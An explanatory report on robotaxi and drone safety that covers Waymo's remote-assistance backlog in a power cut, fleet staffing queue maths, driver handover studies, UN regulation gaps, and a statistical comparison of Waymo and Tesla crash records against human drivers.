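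Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes also ask a remote assistant to confirm their interpretation of the scene. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that these requests came in a concentrated spike. This created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough for an answer to add to the congestion.

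Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time it suspended the service, had its cars pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively, and promised to revise its emergency plans.

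The update should reduce requests, but it also removes a check. If assistants nearly always confirmed the car's own choice, the check mostly caused delay. But if they corrected even one choice in a hundred, 7,000 crossings without the check could include up to 70 bad decisions.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the company's software and assistants treat each car as a separate case.

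The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog, but a lost connection would be harder to fix, because extra staff can't answer requests that don't reach them. A drone that loses its link can follow a route home that its operator loaded before take-off. A robotaxi at a junction where the traffic lights are out needs an equally definite plan for when nobody answers its request.

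### How many helpers a fleet needs

A simple queue shows why a fleet can have plenty of staff on most days and far too few on one. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 cars, and each asks for one minute of help every five hours. Five hours is 300 minutes, so the average number of helpers at work is:

1,000 cars × 1 minute ÷ 300 minutes = about 3.3

The operator needs more than 3.3 helpers, because requests sometimes arrive together. Under a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, cars would wait an average of about a minute with four helpers and about three seconds with six.

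If the power fails and all 1,000 cars ask for help within ten minutes, the operator gets 100 requests a minute and needs about 100 helpers to keep up. The six on duty can answer only 60 requests in those ten minutes, and the last car waits more than two and a half hours. Waits could be even longer, because a car that gets past one dark signal may soon reach another and ask again.

The first calculation is wrong because the cars' problems are not independent. If they were, the chance of 20 or more cars needing help at the same moment would be less than one in a billion. But a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update gives many cars the same problem at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and records from ordinary days are little help in estimating how often one will occur.

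Stopping can fail when many cars do it at once. Other drivers can go around one car stopped in its lane, but 100 stopped cars can keep ambulances out of a district. A safety case that assesses only one car stopping therefore misses part of the risk.

An operator could employ 100 helpers at all times, but they would be idle for about 97% of their shifts. When many cars need the same answer, it would be cheaper for one person to answer them all at once. That person could confirm that the traffic signals are out across a district and tell every car there to treat the intersections as four-way stops. If that instruction were wrong, every car would make the same mistake, so it needs more careful checking than an answer to one car.

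### Remote assistance and remote driving

Another British paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, divides remote support into four kinds. The last column of this table adds what losing the connection would mean for each.

| Kind of support | What the person does | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the driving feature until someone lifts the order | The order can't reach the car |
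| Remote fleet management | Observes the cars without driving them | The cars drive on unobserved |
| Remote assistance | Gives information while the car keeps driving | The car has to decide alone or wait |
| Remote driving | Drives the car from a distance | Nobody is driving, so the car must stop by itself |

Delay matters far more for remote driving. Waymo (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, and a remote driver who needs one second to react, the car would respond after 1.5 seconds. It would travel about 44 metres in that time at 65 mph, and just over 3 metres at 5 mph. Half of the delays are longer than the median, and a remote driver would need to know the worst of them.

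This supports Waymo's decision to let only a specialist team move a stopped car, and only at very low speed. That team works in the United States, while the other assistants work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo requires all its assistants to hold driving licences and checks their driving records.

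Waymo has roughly 70 agents for 3,000 cars. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, though they have since relaxed that ratio. Under the old rule, Waymo would need 1,000 operators. Human Progress takes Waymo's low figure as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That is probably right for a normal day, but it doesn't show that 70 agents are enough in an emergency. If 1,000 cars in one city each needed a minute of an agent's time within the same ten minutes, 70 agents could handle at most 700 of the requests.

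Outside oversight in the United States is limited. In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey sent 14 questions to seven operators (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox), including how often people intervene, where they work, what qualifications they have and how long the connection takes. His office found that delays varied between companies and that each company was deciding for itself how much delay was safe. Markey planned a bill to set standards for delay, location, qualifications and reporting. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he is also concerned about the national security and privacy risks of using staff overseas.

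All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin after an agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals weren't active. The companies' claim is plausible for some mistakes, such as a suggested path that runs into a wall, because the car's own sensors can detect the wall. But a car asks for help when it can't settle a question by itself, so it often can't check the answer reliably. Operators could instead have a second person confirm the riskiest answers, such as whether a school bus is loading, though the car would have to wait longer.

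### Handing over to the person inside

A Level 3 car can also ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. That person needs no radio link, but may have stopped paying attention long before the car asks.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to take over from automation in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the parts the designers couldn't automate. Operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill to do it. They also struggle to keep watching a process in which almost nothing happens. When the automation fails, they first have to work out what state the process is in, often under time pressure.

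She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training. In cars, improving a Level 3 feature can therefore make its remaining handovers more dangerous. A driver who takes over only twice a year gets little practice and may have forgotten how the car signals a request. Airlines can regularly send their pilots to a simulator, but carmakers can't easily do the same with their customers.

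Experiments show how much drivers vary when an automated car asks them to take over. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton published a simulator study of 26 people in an automated car at 70 mph. The requests to take over weren't urgent, and came sometimes while people were watching the road and sometimes while they were reading.

| Before the request | Median time to take over | Range | Distance at the median time |
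|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 4.6 s | 2.0–25.7 s | About 140 m |
| Reading | 6.1 s | 3.2–21.0 s | About 190 m |

The slowest person took nearly 26 seconds to resume control, and the car would have covered about 800 metres in that time. People would probably respond faster in an emergency, since nothing in this experiment forced them to hurry. But the study measured when they resumed control, and a person can grab the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road.

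If a carmaker designs for the median driver, the slowest drivers won't have enough time to take over. UN Regulation No. 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, normally makes the car wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself. That is ample for the typical driver in this study, but less than half the time the slowest one took. The car therefore can't rely on a handover alone and must also be able to stop safely when nobody responds.

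GlobalAutoRegs reports that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, proposed changes to the newer UN rules in autumn 2026. When a handover began, the car would switch off any films or games that it allows only during automated driving. It would warn the driver with a light and either a sound or a vibration, and make the warning stronger if the driver didn't respond. It would then give up control gradually, and could take it back if the driver wasn't controlling the car safely. To count as ready, a driver would have to be in a position to use the controls and have responded appropriately, which would replace the test of holding the wheel. If too little time remained for a handover, the car would stop instead.

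These proposals would help in the seconds around a handover. They don't address the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, because a driver can respond correctly to every warning and still be out of practice at handling a skid.

### What the UN left open

The new UN regulation left several questions about the mitigated risk condition (its name for the minimal risk condition) to a second phase. Britain's list of these questions includes how to define the condition, how to assess its risk, and what the car and its manufacturer must do once the car has stopped. Canada proposed requiring the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it, which would let an assessor question the car's choice of stopping place.

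The reporting rules have a gap. SAE, in *ADS* (2026), noted that manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach the condition, but not when it reaches it in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define. They also don't have to report under that heading if the car gets into a conflict with other road users on the way. The Cruise robotaxi eventually reached a stable stop, but the harm happened during the manoeuvre. A serious collision like that should still appear in other reports. Near misses, such as when a car stops just beyond a bend and drives off before anyone hits it, are more likely to go unrecorded. In July, the drafting group agreed to look later at cases where the choice of stopping place may have contributed to a crash.

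It is also unclear whether cars with and without a fallback user should meet the same standard. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed that after leaving the ODD, both should aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the drafters left out an explanation of how the two would differ because they hadn't fully explored the matter.

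Britain also suggested possible new requirements for what a car does when it expects remote support and doesn't get it. To test for the problem seen in the San Francisco power cut, an assessor could cut off or delay the answers to a whole group of simulated cars and check whether they clear the junctions. The group in charge of the second phase scheduled its first meeting for 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague, and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

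## Do limited systems have better safety records?

Waymo has by far the largest driverless record, and its service is limited, so people often cite its crash figures as evidence for limits. But they may be making any of three claims:

1. Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they run.
2. They are safer because Waymo limits where and when they drive.
3. They would stay as safe if Waymo widened those limits.

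The crash data support the first claim well but barely test the second. They give the third some support for new cities, but not for new kinds of road.

### Waymo's study of 56.7 million miles

The main peer-reviewed evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. They took Waymo's crash data from the reports companies must file with NHTSA, and built the human benchmark from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, which Waymo's driverless service didn't yet use.

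The researchers sorted crashes into 11 types. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly less common. No type was significantly more common.

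A comparison of robotaxis with human drivers has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes after 100 miles has done as well as they did, but dividing crashes by miles would make its crash rate look twice as high as theirs.

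The researchers also adjusted for location. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. The city average is 3. If a robotaxi service does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5. A service with 1 injury crash per million miles then has a crash rate 80% below the human benchmark, compared with 67% below the city average.

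### The record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark for human drivers, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. The table shows its count of injury crashes for the main crash types.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
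|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. These counts include crashes regardless of fault, so some are crashes in which a human driver ran into a Waymo. Better software can only partly prevent those.

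The figure for serious injuries is the most striking, but it depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.8%, which implies about 3 crashes against an expected 58. Counts this small vary a lot by chance, so a fleet that has had 3 crashes could plausibly have a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. That is 1% to 15% of the expected 58, or a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

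The interval has narrowed since two earlier updates. Waymo reported a 92% reduction after 170.7 million miles and a 94% reduction after about 220 million (Waymo, 2026). If the human benchmark stayed the same, all three figures are consistent with a count of three crashes.

| Miles | Expected from human drivers | Implied Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170.7 million | 36 | 3 | 92% | 76–98% |
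| 220 million | 47 | 3 | 94% | 81–99% |
| 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The improvement from 92% to 95% therefore seems to come from extra miles without another serious crash. It may not last, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report, and two late additions would lower the reduction to about 91%. If Waymo's miles and crashes both doubled, the interval would narrow to 89–98%.

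Deaths are too rare to measure even this precisely, and Waymo doesn't report them separately. Human drivers in Waymo's first four cities were in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles on similar types of road. At that rate, there would be about six in 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer by chance about 15% of the time.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024. Many were duplicates, and others described events such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Removing these left 736 crashes.

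Most of the crashes were still too minor to compare with police records, so the three researchers read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%). Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, in about 50 million miles of driving.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%). They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into them about 40% less often, though this could be due to chance. The study had only three cyclist crashes, slightly more than expected and too few to confirm Waymo's large reduction for cyclists.

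Deciding which crashes to include is subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo. They also checked their choices against the federal records, which showed signs of police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes" and 16% of those they had marked "no". The study isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. No other company published enough mileage data for the researchers to calculate a rate.

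Insurance claims offer another way around the problem of unreported crashes, because people have a financial reason to claim whether or not they called the police. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These were liability claims, so the study mostly measured harm that Waymo might have to pay for. A driver who runs into a stationary Waymo would normally have no claim against the company.

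Waymo took part in the claims study, wrote the peer-reviewed one and supplied the mileage for the third. But it publishes its crash identifiers and miles, so other researchers can redo the calculations. The three studies used methods with different weaknesses, and all found large reductions, so one convenient assumption is unlikely to have produced the result.

### How much the benchmark matters

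Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes by human drivers includes an estimate of crashes that drivers never report, which NHTSA puts at about 32% of the total. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national average, and reporting habits differ between cities, but Waymo's injury crash rate is below the benchmark even without it.

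Location makes a bigger difference. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Under-reporting explains only part of this gap. The Teoh figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and many quieter places, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes.

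For all crashes that a person would report, however, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may be responsible. Chance could also have contributed. The San Francisco figure comes from 25 crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

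Empty cars lower Waymo's injury figures too. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody aboard. About 19% of the crashes with an empty car may have injured someone, compared with 45% of those with an occupied one. If the empty cars had carried people and had injuries at the higher rate, Waymo's reduction in crashes that may have injured someone would have been about 66% instead of 75%. The public benefits when there are fewer people to hurt, but that part of the reduction doesn't come from better driving.

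The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo uses a stricter model of an attentive driver when it tests new software, but researchers can't calculate a crash rate for attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The published comparisons therefore estimate the effect of replacing typical driving with Waymo's cars, without establishing that the cars drive as well as a careful person.

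### What one long record can hide

Waymo combines crashes from every software version since its driverless service began. This makes the totals more precise but can hide a bad update. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and ran for four weeks before engineers fixed it, it would cause around 11 extra injury crashes at about 4 million miles a week. Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%.

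Waymo's long-run record is good evidence about its safety on average, but it can't reliably show whether this month's software is as safe as last month's. The software change that led some Waymos to pass stopped school buses ran on the fleet for about two months. Even if it had caused several injuries, the long-run record would have looked much the same. Waymo relies on tests before release to check that a new version is as safe as the last.

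### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

The available crash figures don't allow a fair comparison between Tesla's robotaxis and Waymo's. Such a comparison could help show how well general driving skill works without detailed maps, because Tesla's robotaxis run on end-to-end software.

The first problem is low mileage. In July 2026, Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Human drivers in the IIHS study had about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so over that distance they would average 1.5 crashes and have none about one time in five. Tesla's record would therefore be weak evidence of safety even if everyone agreed on what "notable" meant.

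Tesla had reached a million driverless miles by September. Over that distance, human drivers would have only about 3.3 injury crashes at the rate Waymo uses for them in Austin, and Waymo's cars would have about 0.5 at their own rate there. Human drivers would have one or none about 16% of the time, so a low count from Tesla would still leave considerable doubt about whether its cars are safer than human drivers.

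The second problem is that crash counts can mix supervised and driverless driving. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in about two months. Only four happened in driverless service, all at about 8 km/h or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a test driver aboard. Dividing all eight crashes by the driverless miles would therefore give a meaningless rate.

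Remote operators further complicate the count. In July, Walford (2026) described four Tesla reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, one of which was classed as a remote-operator collision. If a person was steering remotely, the crash reveals little about the driving software, but it still counts against the service, which depends on remote operators when the software gets stuck. The federal form currently combines remote driving with remote advice, and Teoh and colleagues want it to separate the two.

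Redaction is the third problem. Nearly all the crash descriptions in the IIHS study had some information blacked out, a few of them completely. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same concern about Tesla's driver-assistance records. Without a description, researchers can't tell which vehicle hit the other or judge whether a person would have reported the crash.

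Even a readable report can be hard to classify. In September 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders aboard, and one of them later claimed to have sought medical care (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). This would probably count as an injury crash by Waymo's definition, but a human driver who hit the same pothole would be unlikely to call the police.

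Motorhead argues that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have recently risen faster than the miles its robotaxis drive. That would be worrying if it continued, but with so few crashes, two or three more in one month can produce this trend. NHTSA also raised the federal reporting threshold for minor damage in June 2025, so Tesla's robotaxi reports follow different rules from the Waymo reports in the IIHS study.

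*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing each reporting company's mix of crash types with the mix for human drivers. If 40 of every 100 human crashes happen at intersections but only 6 of every 100 robotaxi crashes do, the robotaxis are probably handling intersections relatively well. But a company's mix would stay the same if its crashes of every type doubled, so this method can't show which company is safer.

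Better data still wouldn't turn this into a test of limited against unlimited systems, because Tesla's robotaxis also stay inside geofences.

### Does the safety come from the limits?

Nobody has tested the second claim directly by comparing the same cars with and without their limits. But existing data rule out the simplest explanation, that Waymo chose easy roads. About 22% of human drivers' crashes in the IIHS study happened on freeways, and the researchers removed both those crashes and the freeway miles. Waymo goes further by comparing its cars with people driving in the same parts of each city.

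Robotaxis still gain some advantage from avoiding dangerous conditions. When Waymo suspends service because of a flood, its cars have no miles and no crashes, while people keep driving and crashing. If 2% of human driving took place in conditions that made a crash five times as likely, a robotaxi that drove as well as a person but skipped those conditions would have about 7% fewer crashes per mile. That difference is worth correcting for, but it is far too small to explain a reduction of 82%.

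Limits can also help in ways that such a calculation doesn't measure. Waymo maps an area and tests its cars there before opening it to passengers, and this preparation may make the cars drive better. The crash totals can't separate that benefit from the effect of the software or sensors.

Cruise's record shows that limits alone aren't enough to ensure safety. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared services in San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Both companies ran geofenced services with permits from the same regulators. The study covered only about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and about a million for Waymo, and most of the crashes were probably minor. Still, two limited services in the same city had clearly different results, so system quality evidently matters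 a great deal.

### Would wider limits change the record?

The third claim has better evidence, because Waymo has already widened its limits several times. In Atlanta, one of its newer markets, it had about 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 56 over the same distance, so the reduction was 87%. In Austin it was 84%. Adding cities with similar streets and weather doesn't seem to have made the service less safe.

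Waymo's low crash rates may not hold in snow or on freeways. The cities in its comparison get very little snow, and its published rates cover only surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar concern, since all the data come from urban roads that Waymo had already mapped. We can't tell from a low crash rate at 25 mph how the cars would handle a lorry's burst tyre at 65 mph. One problem when Waymo moved onto freeways was that its cars entered closed lanes, which led California to bar it from freeways.

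Insurers often face the problem of setting a price for a new risk that partly resembles an old one. Their usual method is credibility weighting:

estimated rate = Z × (rate in the new area) + (1 − Z) × (rate in the old area)

Z starts at 0 and approaches 1 as the company gains experience in the new area. Suppose a fleet has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in its old cities and 3 injury crashes in its first 2 million freeway miles, or 1.5 per million. If Z is then one-sixth, the estimate is about 0.83 per million. Choosing how fast Z should rise is the difficult part. An insurer could reasonably rely on the old record for a long time in another warm city, but should give it much less weight for a first winter in Denver.

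Waymo could make this easier by reporting each expansion separately. It already publishes its miles by small map square, so outside researchers could compare the first few million miles in each new district with miles in established districts nearby.

### What crash counts leave out

A car can break the law or endanger people without hitting anything. Waymo's cars have entered closed lanes, for example, which didn't affect the company's crash rate. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that Waymo has cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes in earlier disputes, but California still restricted its freeway driving. The decision was consistent with the crash data, because those data cover surface streets and the danger was to workers on freeways.

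Tesla's record has a similar gap. In October 2026, the federal regulator, NHTSA, began evaluating a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three social media videos and no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cars are putting children at a risk that might not appear in crash data for years.

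Waymo's crash comparison only partly covers the effects of blocked roads. Waymo counts a crash if a driver hits one of its cars stopped in the road, but not if two other cars collide while swerving around it, because nothing touched the Waymo. The rule is reasonable because police records don't usually list an untouched vehicle either. But a fleet that often stops in awkward places could cause crashes that appear only in other people's records. Crash data also doesn't show when a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance.

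Companies could report traffic violations and minutes of blocked road per million miles alongside their crashes. Comparing these violation rates with those of human drivers would be hard, because police notice only a small share of the violations people commit. Regulators could still compare companies with each other, and each company with its own previous month.

### Delivery drones

Delivery drones have no published record comparable to Waymo's. Investigators describe individual accidents, such as the two drones that hit a crane in Arizona, but don't report how many flights the operator completed without trouble. Five crashes in 50,000 flights would be a rate of one in 10,000, while five in a million flights would be one in 200,000. Operators would also have to agree on what counts as an accident. A drone that lands early in an empty field may have failed or correctly followed its fallback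 procedure.

Delivery drones also have no clear human benchmark, because people have never delivered groceries by flying small aircraft over the same suburbs. Accident rates for crewed aircraft are hard to compare with those for drones because they are usually calculated per flight hour and much of the harm is to people on board, while a delivery flight lasts minutes and carries no one.

Drone deliveries are probably best compared with the road trips they replace, but the result depends heavily on the trip. If a customer lives 5 kilometres from the shop, a car makes a round trip of 10 kilometres (about 6.2 miles). At the human rate in the IIHS study, a million such trips would involve about 9 injury crashes. A van that drives 60 miles to deliver 100 parcels would have only about 0.9 per million parcels. To show with 95% confidence that its drones are safer than the car, an operator would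 need about 330,000 flights without an injury. To show that they are safer than the van, it would need about 3.3 million.
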